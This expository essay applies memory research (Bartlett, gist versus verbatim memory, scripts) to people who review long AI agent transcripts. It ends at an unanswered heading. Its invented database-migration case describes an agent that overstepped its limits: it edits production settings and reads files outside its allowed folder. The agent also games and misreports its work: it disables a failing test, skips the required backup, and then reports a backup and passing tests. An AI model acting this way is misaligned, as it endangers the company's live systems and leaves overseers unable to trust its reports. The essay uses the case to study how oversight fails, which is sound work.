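# Reconstructive memory in human reviewers of long AI agent transcripts

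## What reviewers of agent transcripts do and why their memory matters

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. It works through a task over many steps with little human help. Every run produces an agent transcript, which is the full record of the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its commands, the outputs it received and its messages. A reviewer is a person who reads a transcript, or material drawn from it, to judge the agent's conduct.

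Reviewers have to remember what they read at least until they reach a verdict. Psychologists describe human memory as reconstructive, meaning that a person who remembers an event rebuilds it from stored fragments, general knowledge and information picked up later. The rebuilt version is often good enough, but it can contain things that never happened, and the person may not notice. Researchers have studied this with folk tales, word lists and filmed accidents, but nobody appears to have measured it in people who read agent transcripts. The conclusions here about those readers are therefore inferences from other settings, some stronger than others.

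### What a transcript contains and how long it runs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are what the agent had before it acted, including the task, its constraints, the list of tools and any standing instructions from the model's developer. The execution is a loop in which the model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result or error message goes back to the model for the next step. A run may take a handful of these steps or thousands. The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, its grade. In ordinary coding work, the record usually ends with the agent's own report of what it did.

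The middle of a transcript matters because two runs can end the same way even if the agents behaved very differently. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. Both would get the same score on a pass-or-fail measure.

Researchers usually measure transcript length in tokens, the chunks of text a model processes, each about three quarters of an English word. The coding-agent transcripts in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) have a median length of 36,000 tokens. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents, which averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, about the length of a short novel. Tool output made up three quarters of that, and the agents' reasoning only 15,300 tokens. Transcripts from research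 agents are longer still. Of the 1,170 in *IdeaTrail* (2026), 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens counting the full record with its formatting, and 70% do counting only the message text. All of these are research collections, and the search runs include only failures, so they are weak evidence of the average length of everyday runs.

A mistake can also happen long before it becomes apparent. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people find the earliest decisive error in each of 1,140 failed runs, which averaged 156 steps. The error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. In one travel-planning run, at around step 73, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a different part of the budget but not the hotel figure. To catch that error at the end, a reader has to remember something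 from step 73 after reading all the steps that followed.

### Who reads transcripts, and how

Evaluators, the people who test AI systems, read transcripts to check whether a test measured what they intended. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, describes using AI tools to find cases in transcripts where models cheated. Incident investigators read transcripts after something has gone wrong. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on roughly 1,300 transcripts. Developers read all or part of a transcript to decide whether to accept an agent's work.

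Ordinary users are reviewers too, and they review differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still watching, but in a different way. Still, a person who no longer approves each step depends more on what they read afterwards.

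The most thorough way to review a run is to read all of it. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each read 20 research-agent transcripts in full and checked every action and claim, some 440 items per transcript. One pass over the 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or between one and a quarter and two and a half hours each. The care paid off in consistency: their agreement score was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the method doesn't stretch very far. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs from a set of hacking tasks, many of them as long as a novel. At the annotators' pace, one pass over those would take somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 hours. (This is rough arithmetic, since the tasks differ and plain reading goes faster than item-by-item checking.)

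So most reviewers read only a sample. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by staff of several government institutes and research groups, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. They suggest that the five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more useful than the whole transcript. They also recommend picking out odd cases, such as a success in suspiciously few steps. This advice is sensible for learning what a large collection looks like, but riskier for judging a single run. A reviewer who read only the last forty steps of the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected would have missed the decisive error in at least half of them.

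A reviewer may also start from an account of the run, either a summary written by a person or program other than the agent, or the agent's closing report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared closing reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action in the run recovered roughly a fifth of the record. The test had no human readers, but it gives some idea of how little of a run reaches a developer who only reads the report and glances at the changed code.

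Finally, a reviewer can check passages that a program or a second model has flagged as suspicious. Liang and colleagues built their collection this way. An AI assistant proposed where the error might be and why, and four annotators confirmed, corrected or rejected each proposal. Automated flags also miss cases. Dubois and colleagues describe a simple scanner that looked for agents refusing a task by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals that contained none of the obvious keywords.

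Reviewers mix these methods, so a reviewer may know some steps from reading them, some from a summary and some only from a flag.

### An invented case

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its customer database to a new system. The instructions at step 1 contain four rules. The agent must make a backup before changing anything. It may change the settings of the test system but not those of the production system, which real customers use. It must leave the automated tests in place. It may read files only inside the project folder.

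The run takes 400 steps. At step 12 the agent writes a plan that begins with the backup, but it never runs the backup command. At step 140 it edits the production settings file, whose name differs by one word from that of the test settings file. At step 260 it switches off a test that keeps failing, and at step 310 it reads a file outside the permitted folder. The other steps are routine work, such as listing files, copying tables, fixing small errors and rerunning the tests.

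In its closing report, the agent says that it took a backup and that all tests pass. It did not take a backup, and all tests pass only because the failing test no longer runs. The agent does not mention the production settings or the outside file.

### Bartlett's experiments

The idea of reconstructive memory goes back to Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who began his experiments in 1913 and published them in *Remembering* in 1932. His best-known experiment used "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Two young men meet a war party on a river, and one of them joins it. During the fight he hears that he has been shot, but he feels nothing and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home, tells his story, and dies at sunrise after something black comes out of his mouth. Bartlett wanted to see what educated English readers would do with a story that lacked the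 order they expected.

Wagoner (2015) describes the procedure in full in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*. Participants read the story twice at normal speed. They wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later, then again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Accurate versions were rare. Participants changed "hunting seals" to "fishing" and "canoes" to "boats", and they tended to leave out the young man's excuse that he had no arrows. They omitted or explained details that puzzled them. One participant concluded that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and the story then made sense to him. He could report having made this inference, whereas participants changed seals to fishing without being aware of it.

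The biggest changes came in the first written version, a quarter of an hour after reading, which is much less time than a long transcript takes to read. The first version also set the pattern for the later ones. Bartlett remarked in his chapter on this method, *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, online 2010), that when people reproduce material often, its form becomes fixed very quickly. A reviewer's first notes might become fixed in the same way, though that is a guess.

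Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", and hardly ever exact. His methods were loose by later standards, and several partial replications failed, but in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) reproduced his basic finding. They followed his procedure closely and tested people after 15 minutes, after a week and, where they could still reach them, after six months. The participants forgot much of the story. The longer the delay, the larger the distorted share of what they did write, and at long delays they added material of their own.

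Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory show memory to be unreliable in general. He also reported some impressively accurate recall, including a woman who could still produce two proper names from the ghost story after ten years. There are further reasons for caution in applying his findings to transcript reviewers. An engineer reading the transcript of a database job knows the subject, unlike a Cambridge student reading a ghost story, and is reading in order to check the work. Bartlett thought that people in an experiment take more care than usual, and a reviewer at work may well do the same.

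### Terms from memory research

Later experiments measured such errors and described them using a few terms. Encoding happens during reading, when some of the material enters memory and some doesn't. Retrieval is recalling that material later. If a reviewer skimmed step 140 without taking it in, they can't retrieve it, however good their memory is.

Researchers test retrieval in two main ways. In recall, people produce the material themselves, as Bartlett's participants did. A reviewer uses recall to answer "What did the agent do before it copied the tables?" In recognition, people see an item and decide whether it occurred, as when a reviewer answers "Did the agent run a backup?" Answering yes is a hit if the item occurred and a false alarm if it did not.

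A reviewer's hit rate (the share of true statements they accept) means little without their false alarm rate (the share of false statements they accept). Suppose two reviewers each judge ten true and ten false statements about a run. Both accept nine of the true ones, but the first accepts two of the false ones and the second accepts eight. Both have a 90% hit rate, yet the second reviewer can barely tell what happened from what didn't. In the database case, answering yes to the backup question is a false alarm, and a reviewer who did so would miss the most serious omission in the run.

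### The transcript stays open

An obvious objection is that reviewers' memory shouldn't matter because, unlike witnesses to a car crash, they can scroll up and reread the transcript.

The objection is correct for any point that a reviewer thinks to check, because looking up a step takes seconds and is more reliable than even the best memory. But reviewers who have the full transcript can still disagree about what it shows. Zhang and colleagues gave 22 annotators complete transcripts, with AI-written summaries to help them navigate. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step as the decisive error only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Faulty memory may not be the reason, since deciding where a failure began is partly a matter of judgement.

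The larger difficulty is that reviewers can't reread everything, so they choose what to reread based on what they believe they have already seen. For example, a reviewer who read the plan at step 12 and later the closing report might remember the backup as done. That reviewer would see no reason to check it and would spend the remaining time elsewhere. A colleague who doubted the backup had run would search for "backup", find the plan and the report, and notice that there is no backup command between them.

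Reviewers also rely on memory while they read, because many steps are wrong only in relation to something much earlier. For example, a rule at step 1 might forbid the agent from reading or changing anything outside the project folder. If the agent opens a file outside that folder at step 310, the step looks routine, because the agent has already opened dozens of files. A reviewer who remembers the rule as forbidding only changes will see no reason to scroll back.

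## Readers keep the meaning and lose the details

Psychologists distinguish gist, the remembered meaning of something, from verbatim memory, which is memory for exact wording, values and other surface details. Gist usually lasts longer. For example, a reviewer may remember most of a rule against reading or changing outside files, but recall it only as a rule against changing them. This is a problem for anyone reading an agent transcript, where a single word in a file path can determine whether an action was permitted.

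### How fast wording fades

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs published an experiment in which 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage they heard one test sentence and had to say whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, such as by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The original sentence came at the end of the passage, or 80 or 160 syllables earlier. It takes less than a minute to say 160 syllables.

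When tested immediately, people noticed all kinds of change. After 80 syllables, they were close to chance at detecting changes of form but still detected changes of meaning well. In Sachs's best-known example, someone sends a letter to Galileo. Listeners soon forgot the exact word order, but they could still tell that a version in which Galileo sends the letter was wrong.

Sachs's participants listened, whereas a reviewer reads and can slow down, so the timing may not carry over. The wrong settings file in the database case could also count as a change in meaning or only in wording, depending on the reviewer. If the reviewer keeps the test and production systems clearly apart, swapping one file name for the other changes the meaning, and Sachs's listeners were good at catching that. The danger is that the reviewer takes in step 140 only as "the agent edited the settings file". The word "production"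 is then a surface detail, and the reviewer will probably forget it. A reviewer 140 steps into a 400-step run may well be reading at that level, though nobody has measured it.

### Sentences that nobody heard

John Bransford and Jeffery Franks showed in 1971 that people also combine what they hear. They started from a sentence containing four simple ideas: "The ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly which was on the table." Participants heard 24 sentences. Some were shorter sentences that expressed one, two or three of these ideas, such as "The ants ate the sweet jelly", and the rest came from three other stories. Participants then said which exact sentences they had heard and how sure they were.

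Participants could not tell the sentences they had heard from new combinations of the same ideas. They were most confident that they had heard the complete four-idea sentence, though no sentence on the list contained all four ideas, according to the original abstract, as reproduced by Psychology Software Tools. But they correctly rejected sentences that mixed ideas from different stories, so they remembered what had happened in each story but not which sentences had described it.

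Later critics thought the confidence ratings had received too much emphasis. They argued that the link between the number of ideas and confidence was small and unstable, and would necessarily shrink as people remembered the specific sentences better. They preferred to look at how often people called a sentence old.

Transcripts also present facts in pieces. Suppose an agent notes in its reasoning that a table contains duplicate rows, works out fifty steps later that the duplicates would double some customers' bills, and then tells the user that the table "needs some cleaning". A reviewer could combine these statements and remember the agent warning the user about double billing, which it never did. That mistake would matter a great deal when judging whether the agent was candid. This example extrapolates from sentences about ants, but both cases involve a reader trying to make sense of several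 partial statements about one situation.

### Two records of one event

Sachs concluded that people remember the form of a sentence only until they have understood it, and then store the meaning. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd later proposed a different account, called fuzzy-trace theory, in which a person stores a verbatim trace of an experience's surface features and, in parallel, a gist trace of its meaning. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, add that people retrieve the two independently, and that verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner. An inaccessible trace may still exist, so on this account the right reminder could bring back a forgotten detail.

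Verbatim traces and traces of meaning both help a person recognise something that really occurred, but they have opposite effects when a false item has the same meaning. Liu and Brainerd give the example of someone who has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow" and is asked about "maple". They can reject "maple" if they remember the actual words, but may accept it if they remember only that they read the names of some trees. As the verbatim traces fade, people should still recognise most of what they saw, but also accept more things that only resemble it.

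The best-known demonstration of such errors uses word lists. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived a procedure that James Deese had published in 1959. They read students six lists of 12 words, each made up of words related to one that was left out. One list had words like "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" but not "sleep". When the students wrote down what they had heard, they included the missing word 40% of the time. A second experiment used longer lists and asked people who recognised a word whether they remembered hearing it or just knew that it had been there. For lists they had already tried to recall, people said they remembered hearing 72% of the missing words that they wrongly recognised.

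In *How gist and association affect false memory*, Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025) repeated the recognition test on a larger scale, without asking for recall first. The 530 students heard 15-word lists in batches of six or seven, did two minutes of arithmetic, and then judged single words as old or new. They accepted 66% of the words they had heard and 60% of the missing words as old.

There is a rival explanation for these results. Hearing "nurse", "sick" and "hospital" may simply bring "doctor" to mind, through links between individual words, and people later mistake that thought for something they heard. Chang and colleagues therefore compared two properties of each list. Earlier researchers had already compiled figures on how readily its words prompt the missing word in a free association test, and Chang and colleagues collected new ratings of how strongly the words hang together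 in meaning. Shared meaning was the best predictor of false recognition, and association was the best predictor of false recall straight after a list. So each explanation seems to cover part of the effect. A reviewer deciding whether a given step occurred is doing recognition, which is the part where gist did better. (Brainerd is a co-author of both the theory and the study.)

*The distinctions of false and fuzzy memories* (1998), a commentary on fuzzy-trace theory, also credits the theory with explaining well why people accept items related to what they studied. It is less clear why a vague sense of the meaning should feel like a memory of hearing a particular word. Liu and Brainerd propose that a very strong gist trace can produce "phantom recollection", an apparently vivid memory of something that never appeared.

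### From word lists to connected text

Word lists are not much like transcripts. Psychologists build them so that every word is associated with one missing word, and the listener has no reason to care which words were there. The steps in a transcript follow from one another and serve a goal, and the reviewer is looking for faults. A 60% error rate on word lists is therefore very weak evidence of how often reviewers will make such errors. The lists are useful mainly for isolating the mechanism.

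Connected text is a closer match to a transcript. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) reports an experiment by Susan Zimny with 18 short texts about familiar events, such as a trip to the cinema. Separate groups of readers took a recognition test right after each text, or 40 minutes, two days or four days later. The test mixed original sentences with four kinds of new ones: close paraphrases (which might differ from the original by a single word), statements that readers could easily infer, plausible statements that didn't follow from the text, and unrelated statements.

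Kintsch and colleagues converted the answers into d′ (sensitivity), a measure of how well a person distinguishes things that occurred from things that did not, where zero means not at all. They then compared scores between types of sentence to separate three kinds of memory. If readers accept originals more readily than paraphrases, they remember the wording. If they accept paraphrases more readily than inferences, they remember what the text stated. If they accept inferences more readily than other plausible statements, they remember the situation the text described.

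Readers remembered the wording only on the immediate test. They had lost it by 40 minutes, which is less time than the annotators of research-agent transcripts spent on a single run. Memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Memory for what the text had stated weakened but was still above zero after four days, which suggests that reviewers keep some ability to tell what a transcript reported from what they worked out for themselves.

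The texts were only 150 to 200 words long and described events that follow a familiar course, so readers could easily mistake their own inferences for statements in the text. Kintsch and colleagues warn that forgetting rates depend on the material and the task, and that in other settings people often remember surface features for a long time.

### The conjoint recognition model

Someone who says "yes, that happened" may remember the detail, remember only the meaning, or be guessing. Brainerd and colleagues developed the conjoint recognition model in the late 1990s to separate these cases. Stahl and Klauer (2008), in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*, describe it as a sequence of steps. V is the probability that a person retrieves the verbatim trace (memory of the detail), G is the probability that they retrieve the gist (memory of the meaning) if they don't retrieve the verbatim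 trace, and b is the probability that they guess "yes" if they retrieve neither.

For a true detail, all three routes lead to acceptance:

V + (1−V)G + (1−V)(1−G)b

For a false detail with the same gist, verbatim retrieval leads to rejection, because the person remembers what was really there. Only the other two routes lead to acceptance:

(1−V)G + (1−V)(1−G)b

Nobody can observe V and G directly, so the experimenters give three groups different instructions. The first group accepts only items that were on the study list, the second accepts only new items that resemble studied ones, and the third accepts both kinds. When an item was on the list, people who retrieve its verbatim trace accept it in the first group and reject it in the second. The model assumes that people who retrieve only the gist accept it in both. If these two groups guess at the same rate, V is therefore the difference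 between their acceptance rates for studied items. Stahl and Klauer point out that the evidence for the assumption about gist is indirect, and they treat the model as a measuring tool, not a full theory of recognition.

Some invented values show how the model behaves. The table sets G at 0.7 throughout.

| V | b | True details accepted | False details accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
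| 0.2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

When V falls from 0.6 to 0.2 with no guessing, acceptance of true details drops only a little, from 88% to 76%, while acceptance of false ones doubles. If you asked a reviewer only about things that really happened, you would hardly notice the decline. Guessing hides it further. In Zimny's experiment, people became more willing to say yes over time. With this effect added, in the third row, the reviewer accepts 83% of true details, nearly as many as at the start, and 63% of false ones.

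The formulas differ by exactly V because their gist and guessing terms cancel out. So in this simple version, a reviewer who grasps the gist better accepts more true details and more false ones, but is no better at telling them apart.

These numbers probably underestimate how often people accept false details, because they are calculated with the same V for true and false details. Stahl and Klauer's version of the model has a separate V for each, and they expect it to be lower for false details, since a wrong detail is a worse reminder of the original than the original itself. If V were 0.6 for true details but only 0.1 for false ones, people would accept 63% of the false ones instead of 28%.

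The gap between the two values can be large. Liu and Brainerd reanalysed an experiment in which 146 people studied words and later saw some of them again, along with new words that were spelled similarly. The estimated chance of retrieving the verbatim trace was 0.58 when people saw a studied word and 0.03 when they saw a lookalike. The test used Stahl and Klauer's simplified procedure, in which every participant classifies items as old, similar or new. Liu and Brainerd think this format makes it especially hard to recall the original word when shown a lookalike, and the older procedure has given substantially higher values. The result may still be relevant to transcripts, because file names that differ by one word are also lookalikes.

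### The wrong settings file

Suppose the reviewer of the database run noticed the name of the production settings file at step 140, but V for that name has fallen to 0.2 by the end of the transcript. With the other invented values unchanged, the reviewer would accept the statement "the agent edited the test settings file" 56% of the time, and the true statement about the production file 76% of the time. These add up to more than 100%, so some reviewers would accept whichever statement they were given.

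In practice, reviewers may never be shown either statement. They ask themselves whether the agent followed its instructions, which allow it to change the test settings, so their question already refers to the wrong file. They remember an edit to a settings file, which fits that permission, so they have no reason to go back to step 140.

The same reasoning applies whenever one value is wrong in an otherwise ordinary action. An agent might delete records older than 30 days when the instruction was to delete those older than 90, or send a report to a client whose name resembles the right one. The reasoning doesn't apply to the missing backup, because there was no backup step whose details a reader could forget. A reader who remembered one would have to be drawing on something else, such as their script, which is their knowledge of the steps a familiar activity usually includes.

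In the model, a low V can mean either that a reviewer forgot the file name or that they overlooked it while reading, because both leave the same gap in memory.

### When details survive

Experts remember more of a text in their own field than other readers do, and they retrieve it faster. It is less certain that they remember its exact details better. Kintsch and colleagues describe a test in which 39 people read short introductions to the programming language LISP. None of them knew LISP, but half were proficient in Pascal, and the rest had never programmed. Given enough time, both groups correctly judged 93% or 94% of the sentences taken word for word from the text. The programmers did better only on statements that followed from the text without appearing in it. Scores that high leave little room for a difference, so the test doesn't rule out an advantage for experts on harder material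 or after a longer delay. But it is a reason not to assume that a good engineer will remember file names.

Expertise might change which details count as meaning. An engineer who has broken a live system by editing the wrong file is unlikely to read "production" as just part of a name. That engineer may read step 140 as "the agent touched production", which is gist and so should stay in memory. This is a guess, but it fits Sachs's finding that changes of meaning stayed noticeable.

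Repetition helps more directly. When Stahl and Klauer showed people words more than once, V rose for those words and G did not change. But as repetitions increase, false memories first become more common and then rarer, presumably because the gist builds up before the details do. If the same is true of transcripts, a second quick skim could make a reviewer more willing to accept a plausible error, and the reviewer would have to reread more closely to accept fewer of them.

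Stahl and Klauer also found that people were better at rejecting a false word when the test had just shown them the real one, as when "couch" came right after "sofa". For a reviewer, the equivalent is looking at the actual path just before answering. Studying more members of a category had the opposite effect, because it raised G, and a higher G means more false acceptances. An agent that correctly edits a dozen test files before it edits one production file may create the same conditions.

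Warnings can also help if they come beforehand. People made fewer errors when experimenters told them about the word-list illusion before they heard the lists. A warning after the lists had no effect, presumably because by then people had either stored the details or not. Similarly, a reviewer who knows from the start that production settings are off limits can check each path as it comes up, while one who learns the rule afterwards has to rely on memory or reread the transcript.

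## Readers remember routine steps that never happened

A reviewer who sincerely remembers the database agent running its backup, when it never did, has a false memory. One likely source is the reviewer's script for such jobs, meaning the steps they expect those jobs to include.

### What a script contains

In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people organise their knowledge of everyday activities into scripts. A script holds the usual steps of an activity in order, along with the people and objects usually involved. Someone who reads that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left can infer that he ate the lasagna, although the text never says so.

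Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested whether people share such scripts. Each of 161 students listed about 20 things people do in one of five situations, such as attending a lecture or visiting a doctor. The 33 who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions in total, and all but four were mentioned by more than one student.

A step is routine if the reviewer's script for the task includes it, and unusual otherwise. Nobody seems to have collected scripts for database migrations, but most engineers would probably list a backup near the top.

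Bower and colleagues then tested how scripts affect memory. They wrote stories of about eight lines that each included only some of the steps in a script. In one, John checks in with the doctor's receptionist and looks through some magazines, but his arrival is left out. Eighteen students read 18 of these stories and wrote them down from memory 20 minutes later. When they had read only one story based on a given script, 19% of the actions they wrote down were routine steps that the story had left out. When they had also read a related story, such as a visit to the dentist, the share rose to 31%. With three related stories it was 28%, and Bower and colleagues could not explain why it stopped rising.

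In a recognition test half an hour after reading, 45 other students rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Their ratings averaged 5.46 for steps the story had stated, 3.91 for routine steps it had left out, and 1.71 for other false statements. The students could still distinguish the steps they had read from those they had filled in, but the filled-in steps seemed much more familiar to them than other false statements did. Ratings of the missing steps rose to 4.62 when students read two related stories and 4.81 when they read three, while ratings of the stated steps hardly changed.

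That last result is relevant to evaluators, who often read several runs of the same task. A reviewer who has seen two agents take a backup may find it harder to notice that a third did not. This is an inference from eight-line stories about dentists, but the situation is quite similar because in both cases people read several instances of one script and then answer a question about just one of them.

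### Pointer plus tag

Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, tested an explanation known as "pointer plus tag". On this account, a reader of a restaurant story stores a pointer to the whole restaurant script, which covers everything typical, and a separate tag for each action that isn't typical, such as a diner putting a pen in his pocket. This takes much less storage than recording every step, but when the reader later follows the pointer, all the routine steps come back, including those the story never mentioned.

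The tags are there because a memory made only of scripts would lose everything specific to the occasion. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) raises this objection to Bartlett's main theory of recall and points out that his own participants remembered some odd and trivial details.

People should therefore be better at telling which unusual actions occurred than which routine ones did, and they should more often falsely recognise routine actions. Graesser and colleagues found the expected advantage for unusual actions in two experiments. Their readers could not distinguish very typical actions they had read from ones they hadn't. An action's typicality strongly predicted how often people falsely recognised it, but not how often they correctly recognised it.

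Later experiments, including one that Smith and Graesser published in 1981, showed the same pattern. The pattern doesn't seem limited to students. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* (Light, 1983) found that older people remembered less overall, but typicality affected both age groups in much the same way.

Bower and colleagues preferred a slightly different model, in which readers do record the routine steps that a text states, but these records fade. When asked whether a step occurred, readers first search for a specific record of it. If they find one, they confidently answer yes. If they don't, they judge by how active the step is in the general script, and answer yes with less confidence if it is highly active. Every story that uses the script adds to this activity, and readers can't tell which story it came from. That would explain why reading a story about the dentist creates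 false memories of a story about the doctor.

The models differ on whether a reader ever has a usable memory that a particular routine step was in the text. Bower's students had some, since they rated stated steps well above missing ones. Graesser and colleagues found complete failure for the most typical actions, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Bower's account is a little more hopeful for reviewers, because it allows a period after reading when they can still tell a backup that happened from one that didn't.

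### A lecture with a surprise test

Story writers deliberately leave out details that would bore readers, such as each spoonful of soup a character eats, so readers are right to assume that some unmentioned steps took place. An agent transcript is different because the software records every command. If the transcript contains no backup command, the agent didn't make a backup. Perhaps reviewers who know this would not fill gaps as readers of stories do.

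An experiment with a live event gives some reason to doubt that. In *Script processing in a natural situation* (Nakamura, Graesser and colleagues, 1985), a lecturer performed ten planned actions during a 15-minute class. Five were routine, such as pointing to the blackboard, and five were unusual, such as bending a coffee stirrer. A second class saw a different ten. The 40 students did not know they were in an experiment. The lecturer then took them to another room for 20 minutes, while an accomplice removed any traces of his actions, and brought them back for a surprise test on all 20 actions. The students had seen the whole event, yet they said yes to 62% of the routine actions that the lecturer had not performed.

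Hit rates and false alarm rates combine into d′ (sensitivity) as follows:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. For routine actions, z(0.66) is 0.412 and z(0.62) is 0.305, so d′ is 0.107. For unusual actions, z(0.56) is 0.151 and z(0.23) is −0.739, so d′ is 0.890.

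| Type of action | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Unusual | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Nakamura and colleagues give slightly higher averages, 0.15 and 1.02, presumably because they worked out a score for each student before averaging.

The students' hit rate was higher for routine actions, yet they could barely tell which of those had happened. If there is a 50% chance that the lecturer performed a given action, then at these rates a student's "yes" about a routine action raises that chance to only 52%, and a "no" lowers it to 47%. For an unusual action, a "yes" raises it to 71%. If reviewers resemble these students, remembering that the agent did a routine step, such as a backup, is almost no evidence that it did.

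Reviewers may not resemble the students in the lecture study. The students had no reason to watch whether the lecturer leaned on the blackboard, and most people care more about a backup than about a coffee stirrer. A reviewer who has read the rule at step 1 may be looking for the backup. However, a separate group of students had rated the routine actions as only moderately typical of a lecture, about 4.6 on a six-point scale. A backup is probably more typical of a database migration than that, and Graesser and colleagues found that people were worst at telling whether an action had happened when it was highly typical.

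Nakamura and colleagues describe similar results with other materials. People who had sat in a graduate student's office were more likely to falsely remember objects they would expect to find there. After another lecture, students remembered the jokes and announcements better than the content, mainly because they were better at rejecting jokes and announcements that the lecturer had not made.

These errors become more common with time. In *The effect of memory schemata on memory and the phenomenological experience*, Neuschatz, Lampinen and colleagues (2002) showed people a filmed lecture in which the instructor did some expected things, such as writing on a whiteboard, and some unexpected ones, such as smoking a cigarette. People remembered the unexpected actions more accurately. False memories of typical actions were more common when people were tested 48 hours later, and more common still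 after a week. An incident investigator who reads a transcript on Monday and writes it up on Friday is therefore more prone to these errors than someone who reviews a run in one sitting.

### When the reader thinks they know the motive

A reviewer may start reading a transcript with a belief about the agent's goal as well as a script for the task. Owens, Bower and Black (1979), in *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, studied a similar situation using five deliberately dull episodes from the day of a woman called Nancy, who makes coffee, sees a doctor, buys milk, attends a lecture and goes to a party. Some readers first saw three lines saying that Nancy had woken up feeling sick, wondered whether she was pregnant, and didn't know how to tell the professor she had been seeing. The others read only the episodes.

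In the first experiment, 20 students recalled the text after about half an hour. Half of the story versions were about a footballer called Jack who needed to gain weight. Across both characters, students who knew the character's problem added an average of 17.3 statements that were not in the text, while the others added 8.0. In the second experiment, which used only Nancy's story, 17 students recalled the text a day later. Those who knew about her worry added an average of 15.2 statements, and the others added 3.8.

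About half of the details added by students who knew the problem were related to it. The text said that the nurse "went through the usual procedures", but some of these students remembered pregnancy tests. The doctor's remark that his expectations had been confirmed became "Your fears have been confirmed."

Knowing the motive helped students recall more of the five episodes, usually in the right order. But when the experimenters gave everyone the episode titles as reminders, the students who didn't know the motive recalled somewhat more of the actual text. They were also better at recognising sentences from the text, as these average ratings from the second experiment show. A rating of 1 means sure that the sentence was in the text, and 7 means sure that it was not.

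| Type of sentence | Knew Nancy's worry | Did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Really in the text | 3.97 | 2.47 |
| Invented, fits her worry | 3.07 | 6.43 |
| Invented, routine step | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Invented, conflicts with her worry | 5.69 | 4.63 |

Students who knew about Nancy's worry were more confident of the invented sentences that fitted it than of the sentences they had really read. (The items were different, so the comparison is rough.)

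At one step, the database agent switches off a failing test. A reviewer who assumes the agent is helpful might later remember it setting aside an unreliable test to finish the job, while one who suspects the agent might remember it hiding a failure. The transcript may support neither version, just as the text about Nancy never mentioned a pregnancy test.

The table suggests that suspicion would help reviewers only in some cases. Knowing the motive made people less likely to accept invented details that conflicted with it, so a reviewer who thinks the agent cuts corners may be less likely to imagine a backup. But it made people no less likely to accept invented routine steps that were neutral. A reviewer who suspects the agent of stealing customer data has no particular reason to doubt the backup, and would probably imagine it as readily as anyone else. That reviewer might also remember signs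 of theft that were not there.

These were small experiments, and the episodes were vague so that readers could project a motive onto them. Knight and Harris (1993), in *Episodic Refabrication of Biologically Significant Information in Script Recall*, later used the same method and reported results that support earlier findings about scripts. Larger, though less direct, evidence also suggests that people's attitudes shape what they falsely remember. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *False memories for true and false vaccination information*, showed 817 unvaccinated people an invented headline for or against COVID-19 vaccines and asked if they remembered the events it described. Among those with a definite opinion, 15.7% said they remembered them when the headline agreed with their view, and 7.3% when it conflicted. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and their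 planned analysis found a clear effect only for headlines in favour of the vaccines.

Another difference from Nancy's day is that the agent usually writes down its reasons. Nobody has tested whether this leaves less room for projection or leads every reviewer to read with the agent's stated motive in mind.

### Do people remember the expected or the unexpected better?

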